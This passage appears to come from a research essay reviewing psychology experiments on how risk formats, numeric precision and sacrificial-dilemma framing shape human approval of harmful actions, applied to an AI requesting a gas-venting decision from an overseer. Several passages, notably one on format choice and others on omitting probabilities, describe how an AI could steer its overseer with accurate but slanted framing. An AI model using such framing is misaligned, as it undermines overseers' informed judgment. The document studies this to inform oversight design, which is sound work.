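Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Officials were also overconfident when they used words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, only slightly better than the 62% for statements they put at 95%.

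Before the survey, 689 of the officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and 643 did not. The trained group scored 0.274 and the others 0.291, almost entirely because the trained officials gave estimates closer to 50%. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50% every time. The study didn't test whether the effect lasts, or whether the training would lead officials to approve fewer bad proposals.

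Friedman also found that officials were too inclined to believe whichever statement they read. Some judged the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others judged the chance of the reverse. The average answers to two such opposites should add up to 100% at most, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. An officer who receives a request to vent gas considers the statement that the plant will explode, so an officer with this bias would be too ready to believe it and therefore to approve the request.

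Clinicians' own probability estimates can be even less informative. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan asked 137 forensic clinicians to judge eight fictional patients. The clinicians estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years, then said whether the patient should be hospitalized, by force if necessary. About half the clinicians used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The rest used a scale with many small values, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, and a single category for everything above 40%.

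The average stated probability of harm was 41% on the scale with steps of ten and 19% on the scale with small values, yet both groups favoured coercion in about 35% of cases. Among patients given a 20% probability of harm, clinicians would have forced 6% into hospital when using the scale with steps of ten, but 55% when using the scale with small values. Slovic and Monahan concluded that the stated probabilities could be trusted for ranking patients but not for judging how dangerous any of them was.

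They had also run the experiment with 191 young adults, most of them students. More than half of those whose answers varied behaved roughly as if they had a threshold, favouring coercion in nearly every case above some probability and hardly any below it. But the median threshold was 60% on one scale and 20% on the other, each a little over halfway along its scale. This casts some doubt on the idea that an overseer compares an AI's estimate with a fixed personal threshold. Some people may have no threshold until they see the range of probabilities.

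### The same 20% in two forms

These clinicians produced their own numbers, whereas the duty officer receives one from the AI. The officer's situation closely resembles mental health cases in which one expert assesses a patient and another decides what to do. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied how the form of a risk estimate affects forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

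*Affect and Deliberation* (Peters, 2020) reproduces a version of the experiment in which clinicians read about James Jones, who had spent several weeks in a mental health facility. A respected psychologist had assessed him, and the clinicians had to say whether they would recommend discharging him. Some read that patients like Mr. Jones have a 20% probability of committing an act of violence in the first several months after discharge. Others read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would do so. Of the clinicians given the percentage, 21.3% refused to discharge him, compared with 40.6% of those given the frequency.

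Keeping someone locked in a hospital is a harm, and the estimate implied that four out of five patients like Mr. Jones would not have attacked anyone. The change in wording almost doubled the share of clinicians who would have kept him there. Both versions stated the same chance, so this experiment isolates the effect of wording better than the hostage raid does.

The likely explanation is that a frequency makes people picture the violence. When clinicians wrote down what came to mind, a 10% chance prompted remarks such as "Very few people are violent", while "1 out of 10" prompted "He could be the 1 out of 10" and "Some guy going crazy and killing people". Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, argue that people picture the numerator, such as twenty violent patients, and neglect the denominator, which includes the other eighty. They compare this to an experiment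 in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10 because more red beans felt like a better chance, even though they knew the odds were worse.

Slovic and colleagues report that clinicians who made the estimates themselves gave lower ones when asked for frequencies than when asked for probabilities. But for the same estimated likelihood, they judged a patient to be a higher risk if they had expressed it as a frequency. Questionnaires for this research went to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and only 28% replied, so the results may not hold for forensic clinicians in general.

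If mental pictures are the cause, a graphic description of the violence should have the same effect as a frequency. *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002) tested this with 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both made them more cautious about the patient, but only if they worked in forensic facilities. The fact that both changes affected the same people supports the explanation. But since other psychologists weren't affected, the effect on decisions about Mr. Jones may not carry over to other overseers. Perhaps psychologists who work in forensic facilities find violence easier to picture. If so, an officer who has lived through an explosion might react more strongly to a frequency than one who hasn't.

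General psychiatrists show the effect too. In a 2015 experiment, 678 of them read about a patient who might need admission to hospital. The risk was the same in every version, but more psychiatrists chose to admit the patient when it was given as a frequency instead of a percentage, and when it was described as "high" instead of "low". If equal numbers of psychiatrists read each version, the test statistics imply gaps of about ten percentage points at most, roughly half the gap for Mr. Jones, with the adjective making about as much difference as the format. Admitting a patient is also closer to the duty officer's choice than refusing discharge is, because the psychiatrist has to start the harm instead of letting it continue.

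Mr. Jones's 20% is far above the plant's 0.83%. The evidence on rarer events comes from research on health risks, which mostly measured how large a risk seemed rather than what people decided. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* covered chances as small as 1 in 10,000. The same risk seemed lowest as a percentage and progressively higher as "x out of 100", "x out of 1,000" and "1 in x". In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did for three of four treatments, and the difference tended to be larger for more common side effects. These results suggest that an explosion at the plant would seem more likely as "1 in 120" than as "0.83%", but perhaps only slightly.

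If the outcome is dreadful enough, its probability may hardly matter, however it is expressed. Peters describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay for a chance of winning $200, or of meeting and kissing their favourite movie star. Whether the chance was 1% or 100% made a large difference to what they would pay for the money, but not for the kiss. If the prospect of a thousand deaths affects an officer in the same way, 0.5%, 0.83% and 2% will all feel much alike. Peters lists stress and time pressure among the conditions that make people rely more on their feelings, and the incident commander at East Palestine, who had 13 minutes to decide, was surely under both.

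### What jurors mean by "likely"

People can give a small chance even more weight when it is described in words than when it is stated as a frequency. Twenty American states and the federal government have passed laws to detain certain sex offenders after their prison sentences end if they are likely to offend again. Courts disagree about what "likely" means. In Florida it means that reoffending is more probable than not, while the highest court in Massachusetts refused to attach a number to the word.

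In *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues asked 153 people who had just served as jurors in 14 such trials in Texas what chance of reoffending made someone "likely" to reoffend. Texas law gave the jurors no definition. A 15% chance was enough for 81.7% of them, and a 1% chance was enough for 53.6%. In the hostage case, "likely" stood for 65%.

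The jurors had recently decided whether to lock someone up indefinitely, so those who called a 1% chance "likely" may have meant that no risk was acceptable, rather than that they use the word this way in ordinary speech. Knighton and colleagues also conclude that jurors think about risk more in terms of the severity of the harm than its probability. Jurors who had heard lower estimates at trial were more inclined to count a low chance as likely, which would be expected if they were fitting the word to a decision they had already made.

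One argument for giving overseers numbers is that words make it hard to separate how probable a harm is from how much risk is acceptable. A juror who hears "3%" and votes to detain has to accept that 3% is enough, but a juror who hears only "likely" can avoid deciding how much risk is enough. So can an officer who reads that an explosion is "a real possibility".

But correcting people's beliefs about a risk may not change what they do. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019) presented a defendant's risk of violence in several formats to 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Those who read a risk category without a number greatly overestimated the chance of violence, but decisions about sentencing and release did not differ between formats. With so few people per format, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on decisions.

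### Which harm the number describes

Percentages reduced support for a raid, while frequencies increased support for detention. These results are compatible because the first estimates described harm the raid could cause, and the second described harm that could follow if the person was not detained.

| Harmful action | Harm the estimate describes | Form that makes this harm seem greater | Effect on approval |
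|---|---|---|---|
| Raiding the compound | deaths if officials approve | percentages, compared with words | lower |
| Detaining Mr. Jones | violence if clinicians release him | frequencies, compared with percentages | higher |
| Venting the gas | an explosion if the officer refuses | untested, but probably frequencies | probably higher |

In the hostage case, most of the estimates were of harms that could follow if officials approved the raid, such as civilian deaths and executed hostages. The percentages probably made those harms seem more likely than the words did, so approval fell. For Mr. Jones, the estimate was of the harm that could follow if clinicians released him. Stating the risk as a frequency made it more frightening, and more clinicians chose to detain him.

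Whether numbers make people more willing to approve harm depends on which harm the number describes and what the number replaces. For the same case, a percentage can be more alarming than a word but less alarming than a frequency.

This account is still partly conjecture. The two experiments differed in many ways besides the harm that the estimate described, including the participants' profession and the formats compared. A direct test would use a single request in which both choices carry a risk. Some officers would read the danger of acting as a frequency and the danger of refusing as a percentage, and others would read the reverse. If the account is right, officers who read the danger of refusing as a frequency should approve more often.

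An AI could therefore steer an overseer through its choice of format. Suppose the worker at the plant had a good chance of escaping the gas, so that venting carried a 20% risk of killing them. The AI could write that 83 out of every 10,000 faults like this one end in an explosion, and that the worker faces a 20% risk of death. Or it could write that the risk of an explosion is 0.83%, and that of every 100 workers in this position, 20 would die. Both requests state the same facts accurately, but an officer would probably be more willing to approve the first.

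## Experiments on exact and rounded figures

An AI that gives the duty officer a percentage must also choose how precise to make it, such as "0.83%" or "about 1%". Psychologists and marketing researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether extra digits change what people believe. Participants in every condition see a number, so a difference between words and numbers can't explain the results. But in the best-known experiments, participants estimate prices, negotiate or choose products, rather than decide whether to approve a harmful action.

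### What listeners read into an extra digit

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes how listeners treat multiples of five as approximations, and how speakers often round to signal that they don't know the exact value. Most people won't feel misled if a friend says a town is 60 miles away and it turns out to be 63, but they may wonder where the 3 came from if the friend says 63 and it turns out to be 60. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful and relevant, and to give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. Listeners who expect this will assume that a speaker who says 63 has grounds for the 3.

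Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, tested this by changing units. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The gap between the two dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The students took a finer unit to mean a smaller error, although nobody had told them anything about the error. An officer who reads "0.83%" the same way will assume that the AI's estimate could be off by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, when the evidence at the plant may support only a range of 0.05% to 2%.

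People stop making this inference when they doubt the source. In another of the experiments, 128 people read that a new type of car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and estimated how late it would be if the launch slipped. When the news came from the manufacturer's chief research officer, they expected a delay of 17.6 months after reading "2 years" and 9.6 months after reading "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, they expected 17.4 months after "2 years" and 13.8 after "104 weeks", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

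One of the choices involved safety. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to imagine renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike over difficult terrain, and told them it was very important for the device to stay on throughout. They could choose a cheaper device with a smaller safety margin or a more expensive one with a longer battery life. Among those who read that the cheaper device's battery lasted "up to 2 hours", 26% chose it, compared with 57% of those who read "up to 120 minutes". The explanation is less certain than for the construction project, because 120 is also a bigger number than 2 and may simply make the battery life seem longer.

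### Confident advisers

Exact figures also affect how listeners judge the speaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In the first, people saw answers that others had supposedly given to geography questions, and judged those who answered "20.85 miles" to be more confident than those who answered "21 miles". In the second, players guessed prices with help from an audience, in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid players saw suggestions such as "$60" or "$63", then chose whose advice to take in later rounds, and preferred the people who had given more exact figures.

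Trusting exact figures more is sensible when they come from people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more exact estimates tended to be more accurate, and that the number of digits gave information about accuracy beyond people's stated confidence. A person with only a vague idea of a distance will seldom give it as 20.85 miles, but a program can print two decimals for any estimate.

Seeming confident is only useful to an adviser if people then follow the advice. Researchers commonly measure this with the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) defines as follows:

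weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts the chance of an explosion at 3%, reads the AI's estimate of 1% and settles on 2%, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the AI would give a weight of 0, and adopting its figure would give 1.

Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested two predictions in a preregistered experiment with 195 people. The first was that people follow advice more closely the more exact it is, because they treat exactness as a sign of quality. The second was that the influence of advice rises with exactness and then falls, because advice that is too exact looks foolish. The results favoured the first prediction. Advice taking didn't fall off as the advice became more exact, though it didn't increase at every step.

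People who followed the advice more also tended to rate its quality more highly. That fits the idea that extra digits persuade people by making advice look good, but Schultze and Loschelder didn't manipulate perceived quality, so they couldn't show that it was the cause. A much larger body of evidence also fits this idea. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. Of the sample and task characteristics it examined, only information suggesting that the advice was good was independently associated with how much people followed it.

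### Where experts lose patience

Negotiation research offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve the speaker. People who adjust from a given number usually end up too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, found in five studies that people adjust less when the starting number is exact. They proposed that an exact number brings to mind a finer scale. Someone who starts from $28,000 might adjust in steps of $1,000, while someone who starts from $27,750 might adjust in steps of $50 and end up closer to the starting number. FORRT's replication database entry, *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, lists one later attempt to repeat part of this work, which confirmed the main result.

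The two explanations make different predictions about numbers that are far too exact. If exact numbers work by suggesting a finer scale, more exactness should always keep people closer to the number. If they work by making the speaker seem competent, they should stop working once they make the speaker seem incompetent, and experts should notice that first. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports 49 published studies of exact starting numbers, all of which found that more exact numbers had more influence. Publication bias may partly explain this agreement. Most participants in those studies were amateurs, so the paper's own five experiments, with 1,320 people in total, also included professionals.

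In the first experiment, 223 estate agents and 230 people with no professional experience of negotiating read about a house and stated the most they would pay for it. The asking price was about €980,000, given with up to eight significant digits, such as €981,218.37. For the amateurs, each extra digit raised the top price by about €29,500, even though the asking price barely changed. For the agents, the best-fitting curve rises from a top price of about €641,000 with two digits to about €724,000 with five, then drops to about €616,000 with eight. Jewellers judging a diamond necklace showed the same pattern, also peaking at about five digits. The difference in curvature between experts and amateurs was not quite significant in either experiment alone (p = 0.067 and 0.083), but it was clear when Loschelder and colleagues pooled all five experiments.

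The participants in another experiment were car mechanics and car salespeople. Both groups knew cars well, but a typical mechanic negotiated one sale a year, while a typical salesperson negotiated 125. They said how much they would pay for a used Peugeot.

| Seller's asking price | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
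| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| The same, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The price in cents put off the salespeople but not the mechanics. The salespeople's resistance largely disappeared when the seller explained that the price was an expert's appraisal, corrected for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. The seller never said how much each correction changed the price, so nobody could have checked the arithmetic. In the final experiment, 171 recruiters considered a job candidate's salary request, and giving reasons had a similar but weaker effect (p = 0.063).

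These results make it doubtful that expertise would protect the duty officer. The mechanics knew as much about cars as the salespeople did but still reacted like amateurs, because they lacked experience of how people arrive at asking prices. An officer may likewise know the plant thoroughly and have little idea how an AI arrives at a probability. "0.83%" also has only two digits, far fewer than it took to make the estate agents suspicious, although when a figure looks too exact presumably depends on what people are used to. Loschelder and colleagues expect no such resistance in stock trading, where very exact numbers are normal, and the same may be true in a control room full of digital readouts. An AI can also give plausible reasons for almost any figure.

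### When the figure comes from a computer

Loschelder and colleagues also suspect that experts' resistance depends on having a person to look down on. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found evidence that the source matters. They told 112 people that a DVD player was priced at either $30 or $29.75 and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed that the cost was $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the exact one. When it came from a computer program, they guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, so the extra digits had no detectable effect. Zhang and Schwarz concluded that people read meaning into digits only when they think somebody chose them.

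That reassuring result may not apply to the AI at the plant, because the program in the experiment was an unusual source. It calculated the average price at three shops, and people expect an average to come out with odd cents. An officer who knows that "0.83%" is one explosion divided by 120 faults might ignore its decimals for the same reason. An AI that writes a request in full sentences and argues for it seems much more like a speaker than that program does. The experiment was also small, with about 28 people reading each version.

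Later work with AI recommendations did find an effect. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) found across five studies that consumers rated recommendations more highly, and were more inclined to act on them, when the AI gave exact information. Three of the studies suggested that exactness worked by raising trust. Its effect also depended on how accurate the AI's information was and how good the recommended products were, so digits may matter less to people who have other ways of judging the advice. An exact price from an AI can also arouse suspicion, according to *When Precision Backfires* (2026), which looks at whether tourists feel they are being charged more than other people, a concern that does not apply to an officer reading a probability.

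The most relevant experiment showed people the probability of a bad outcome, and its results differ from those of the other experiments. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, had 3,422 American adults answer questions on a mock website, which then showed each of them an estimate of their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The estimate was always about 2%, with up to three decimal places. The decimals put it slightly above 2% for half the participants, as in the table, and slightly below for the other half.

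| Risk shown | Found it highly believable | How large it felt (0 to 1) | Recalled it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 0.21 | 93% |
| 2.1% or 1.9% | 45% | 0.24 | 83% |
| 2.13% or 1.87% | 45% | 0.23 | 70% |
| 2.133% or 1.867% | 42% | 0.26 | 43% |

Decimals made the estimate slightly less believable but made the risk feel slightly larger, whether they raised or lowered the figure. Both effects were tiny, accounting for less than 0.5% of the variation in ratings. If they carry over to the plant, "0.83%" would make an explosion feel a little more threatening than "1%" would, but it would also make the AI seem a little less credible, and the two effects might well cancel out.

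It is unclear why decimals did not impress people here. Witteman and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to understand, and that people struggle to apply a figure like 2.133% to themselves because they will either get the disease or not. Most participants also had nothing to compare the estimate with when they first rated it. When they later saw a second estimate with a different number of decimals, between 62% and 80% called the two equal on each quality. Those who saw a difference more often called the longer number accurate and scientific, but the shorter one believable. An officer who handles one request at a time is more like the participants making the first rating.

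The largest effect in the table is poorer memory for precise numbers, though much of it comes from having more digits to remember. When Witteman and colleagues counted any answer within 50% of the original as correct, 96% of people remembered the whole number and about 94% remembered the others. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found a similar effect in news stories, where readers of round numbers were better at recalling roughly what the exact values were. Poorer recall matters if the officer has to compare tonight's estimate with last week's, or repeat it to a manager over the phone.

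None of these experiments varied how much was at stake. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026), a University of Washington thesis, varied the stakes but not the figures. Su asked 227 people to imagine someone getting advice from a chatbot about a hacked account or about wearing a mask, with the danger either high or low. The "precise" chatbot answered in a terse, numbered list, and the "supportive" one gave much the same advice more warmly. People who thought the AI competent and reliable were more willing to follow its advice at both levels of danger, whereas feeling cared for was linked to following the advice only when the danger was low. If decimals do make an AI seem competent, they could therefore still influence people when the danger is high. But the terse style hardly raised trust in the AI's competence (p = 0.079), and a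 hacked account is far less serious than a thousand deaths.

### Which way the digits push

When exactness has an effect, it usually keeps people closer to the stated figure, which can work for or against approval. Zhang and Schwarz's 2012 experiments include an example of each. "104 weeks" made people expect a shorter delay to the new car, which is what its manufacturer would want. In another experiment, a trustworthy power company promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours", and the more exact unit made people less optimistic. They gave the company a 43% chance of finishing at least a day early if they read "4 days", but only 17% if they read "96 hours".

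An officer who has sat through dozens of false alarms will tend to adjust the AI's estimate downward. If the officer discounts "0.83%" less than "about 1%", the decimals make approval of venting more likely. A colleague who once saw a tank explode may adjust the estimate upward, and if the decimals reduce that adjustment too, they make refusal more likely. If the AI's figure were 0.04%, below the break-even point, extra digits could strengthen the case for leaving the worker alone.

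Exact figures may do more damage to a decision about whether to wait. Students who read "52 weeks" thought less could go wrong with the schedule than those who read "1 year". An officer who draws the same conclusion from "0.83%" has little reason to send an engineer to the valve, because the risk already seems to be known. Skipping a worthwhile inspection leads to more deaths on average, even if the officer would also have vented after reading "about 1%".

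## Experiments on killing some people to save more

The request to vent gas is a sacrificial dilemma, a case in which saving some people requires harming others. Psychologists have studied such cases for decades, mostly by asking whether someone should kill one person to save five. A smaller group of experiments varies how many people would die, how many would live, and sometimes how likely each outcome is. None of these experiments involves an AI, and any probabilities they give are round percentages. They can therefore show how people respond to the stakes and the probability in a request, but not whether "0.83%" has a different effect from "about 1%".

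### Lives saved for each death

Ryazanov and colleagues defined the expected ratio to test whether people's judgments follow it. In their first study, 110 people recruited online read about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack, but only through a plan that kills one or more bystanders or puts one at risk. Each person read one version and rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that Harry should go ahead. The table counts any rating above zero as a decision to act.

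| Harry's plan | Expected ratio | Would act |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 81% |

An expected-value maximizer would act in every row, and an absolutist would refuse whenever the plan was certain to kill. Few participants can have been either, since only 27% accepted the worst trade and only 20% rejected trading one life for a hundred. If the groups were alike, about half of people would refuse the worst trade but accept one life for a hundred.

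Ryazanov and colleagues interpret this as a sign of threshold deontology, with thresholds far below the thousand lives that philosophers tend to mention. The venting request, at 8.3, falls in the range where people disagree. But at most 30 people read each version, so the percentages are rough, and the gap between 27% and 48% could be chance. Each person also judged only one plan, so the researchers inferred thresholds from differences between groups and did not observe anyone's judgment change as the numbers changed.

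Few people seem to care about the net number of lives saved rather than the ratio. In the second study, every plan saved twice as many people as it killed, and people were about as willing to kill 100 as to kill one. In one story, 49% would kill one person to save two, 48% would kill ten to save 20, and 59% would kill 100 to save 200, differences that could be due to chance. Another group read a more detailed story about Bob, who can stop a stray missile from hitting a house by firing a rocket, although the explosion will kill people standing in a field. The corresponding figures were 80%, 80% and 77%. Each version had fewer than 50 readers, so the study could have missed a small effect of the net number, but any such effect must be much smaller than that of the ratio.

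The change of story had a much larger effect. Support for killing one person to save two was 49% with Harry and 80% with Bob, a gap about as large as the one between saving two people and saving 100 in the first study. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people may judge more firmly when a case is easier to imagine. The stories also differ in whether the plan depends on the deaths, which many philosophers think important. Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, but the deaths in the field do nothing to stop the missile. The doctrine of double effect holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. The worker's death at the plant is also a side effect, so the missile story is probably the better guide to what a duty officer would do.

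### Uncertain deaths and uncertain rescues

The third study, with 616 people, used the missile scenario again but made the harm uncertain. As the chance of killing the people in the field fell, their number rose, so the ratio of lives saved to expected deaths stayed the same. This made no significant difference to approval. To save five people, 86% would kill one person for certain, and 92% would take a 1% chance of killing 100. Approval rose with the ratio, from 72% when it was 1.25 to 74% when it was 2 and 88% when it was 5.

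In the fourth study, with 603 people, the uncertainty was instead about whether the missile would hit the house if Bob did not fire. If he fired, the people in the field would certainly die. For example, Bob could kill one person to save five who were sure to die, or kill one person to remove a 1% chance that 500 people would die. The table shows the share of participants who thought Bob should fire.

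| Trade | 1% danger | 10% | 20% | 50% | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 4, save 5 on average | 27% | 51% | 66% | 45% | 72% |
| Kill 1, save 2 on average | 50% | 62% | 62% | 80% | 87% |
| Kill 1, save 5 on average | 44% | 67% | 70% | 78% | 93% |
| All three trades | 40% | 60% | 66% | 68% | 84% |

Support rose from 40% when the danger was 1% likely to 84% when it was certain. Someone who judged only by the expected ratio would give the same answer across each of the first three rows, where that ratio is constant. Raising the ratio from 1.25 to 5 increased support much less, from 53% to 71%.

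People would even accept a worse trade for certainty. 72% supported killing four people to save five who were sure to die. Only 44% supported killing one person to remove a 1% danger to 500, although this saves four times as many lives per death on average. About 40 people read each version, which probably explains the uneven results in the middle of the table, but a 28-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

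The venting request, with one death, a 0.83% danger and 1,000 people at risk, most resembles the version that 44% supported. Its expected ratio is higher, but raising the ratio from 2 to 5 did not increase support when the danger was 1%. If an AI stated the chance of an explosion honestly, about half or more of its overseers might therefore be unwilling to vent.

Ryazanov and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people generally prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value, and they may treat lives saved as a gain. The second is that if the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue, it is hard to justify killing someone to protect people who would probably have been fine anyway.

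People may also not feel that 500 deaths are a hundred times as bad as five. The fourth study can't rule this out, because the number at risk always rose as the chance fell. But the same was true in the third study, where people who neglected large numbers should have found a 1% chance of killing 400 far more acceptable than killing four for certain. Support was 78% for the 1% chance and 64% for the certain deaths, a gap of 14 points. The gap was six points at one of the other two ratios and zero at the other. In the fourth study it was 44 points, so most of that effect probably comes from the uncertainty of the rescue.

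The probability of the danger affects people's judgments separately from the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost. An expected-value maximizer would call this a harmful mistake, while someone who believes that killing requires a near-certain justification would consider it principled. An AI that reports only "8.3 expected lives saved for one lost" omits the probability, which many overseers would want to know.

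### What people assume when the chance is missing

"One to save a thousand" leaves out even more. It inflates the expected ratio and makes a rescue that will probably prove unnecessary look certain. The fourth study suggests that the uncertainty would have lowered people's approval of the plan even at the same expected ratio. Leaving out the probability may therefore increase approval. This is an inference, because Ryazanov and colleagues told all participants how likely the missile was to hit and did not compare requests with and without that probability.

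The inference holds only if, when a probability is missing, people assume one that is too high. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, measured what people believe when a story presents its outcomes as certain. They gave each of 401 people one of two dilemmas. In one, a truck driver must either swerve into a bystander or knock a car with five people in it off a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. In both stories, Shou and Song stated outright that the five would live if the one died.

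Participants didn't believe that the five would certainly survive. On average, they gave the five about a 74% chance if the driver swerved in the truck story, and about 40% if the participant obeyed the gangster in the hostage story. Among those who had to choose between the two deadly options, 73% favoured killing the one in the truck story and 41% in the hostage story. Within each story, people who thought the five were more likely to be saved were more willing to kill the one.

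Participants might have adjusted their estimates to justify their choices, but Shou and Song got much the same estimates when they asked before participants chose. The estimates also hardly changed when participants had a third option in which nobody died, and so had nothing to justify. A follow-up by Shou, Olney and colleagues, *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, again found that perceived chances were linked to choices, whatever the type of dilemma. But doubt about the outcomes can't fully explain why some people refused to kill, because nearly all of them gave estimates that made killing the better option by expected value.

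Shou and Song's participants put the chance that the five would die if nobody acted at roughly 70%. An officer who reads "one to save a thousand" would probably discount the claim in a similar way, but not nearly enough. If the officer also put the chance of the explosion at roughly 70%, that would still be more than 80 times the AI's own estimate of 0.83%.

Leaving out information about the victims can have a similar effect. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don’t know can hurt you*, asked 464 Americans whether a US pilot should bomb a farmhouse to kill an Islamic State fighter known for making chemical weapons, when a second person inside would also die. 24% said the pilot should fire when the second person was an innocent farmer, and 78% when it was another Islamic State soldier. When the pilot knew nothing about the second person, 59% said the pilot should fire. If support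 rises linearly with the chance that the second person is an enemy, people treated the stranger as roughly 64% likely to be a soldier, with no evidence for it. They also rated the stranger as more deserving of death than any of the known civilians, including one who sympathized with the extremists. A repeat in 2020 with 271 people found a similar pattern.

Describing the options completely can also persuade people. The Psychonomic Society describes an experiment by Kusev and colleagues on the dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless the participant sacrifices one. The usual version describes only what happens if the participant acts. Kusev and colleagues added what happens if the participant does nothing, so the choice was between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. The odds that people would save the five were nearly 20 times higher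 with the fuller version, and people also decided faster.

Some of that may come from calling inaction a sacrifice. With the same wording, the officer at the plant would have to choose between sacrificing one worker to save a thousand people and sacrificing a thousand people to save one worker. This would leave out the more than 99% chance that refusing to vent sacrifices nobody, even though the options would look balanced and complete.

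High ratios may be especially persuasive to someone who is busy or in a hurry. Many psychologists believe that accepting a death for the greater good takes mental effort, so distracted people should refuse more often, but the evidence is mixed. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, varied the ratio in three experiments. They also varied how much else people had to keep in mind in one experiment, and put some people under time pressure in the other two. At high ratios, such as one killed to save 500, more people accepted the killing, and mental load and time pressure no longer affected their answers.

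Ryazanov and colleagues object that some of these stories were not true sacrificial dilemmas, because the victim would have died with everyone else if nobody acted. Killing someone is much easier to accept when that person is about to die anyway. If the same stories appeared at every ratio, this flaw can't explain why the high ratios got more support. But it makes the result a poor guide to the plant case, where the worker would almost certainly survive if the action were refused.

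The experiments also gave people a ratio with no probability attached. A tired officer can grasp "one to save 500" at once, while "a 0.83% chance of losing a thousand" takes some arithmetic. Further experiments could test whether time pressure widens the gap in approval between the two. If it does, leaving the probability out of a request would increase approval most when officers have no time to ask for the probability.

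### Civilian deaths in war

Military officers have to make such trades under international law. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain. This rule amounts to a threshold, but the law doesn't specify where it is.

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) asked 289 scholars of the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens how much civilian harm would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The scholars and officers, unlike the public, responded properly to the factors that ought to matter, but within each group the experts did not come reasonably close to agreeing. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* adds that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.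 In the same article, Sulitzeanu-Kenan attributes the difficulty to the need to multiply the value of a target by a coefficient that nobody can supply to get a permitted number of deaths.

An exact forecast from an AI wouldn't establish how many civilian deaths are acceptable. If one officer's limit for a target is five civilian deaths and another's is 30, approval of a strike forecast to kill 12.4 civilians depends on who is on duty. Anchoring may also affect an officer without a settled limit. If the officer reads in a request that similar strikes have killed 20 civilians, 12.4 could seem moderate.

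People's limits on how many deaths they will accept can also be so loose that a twentyfold increase hardly affects their approval. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran started by attacking a US warship. The president could continue a ground invasion, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Some participants read that a nuclear strike on the city would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill two million.

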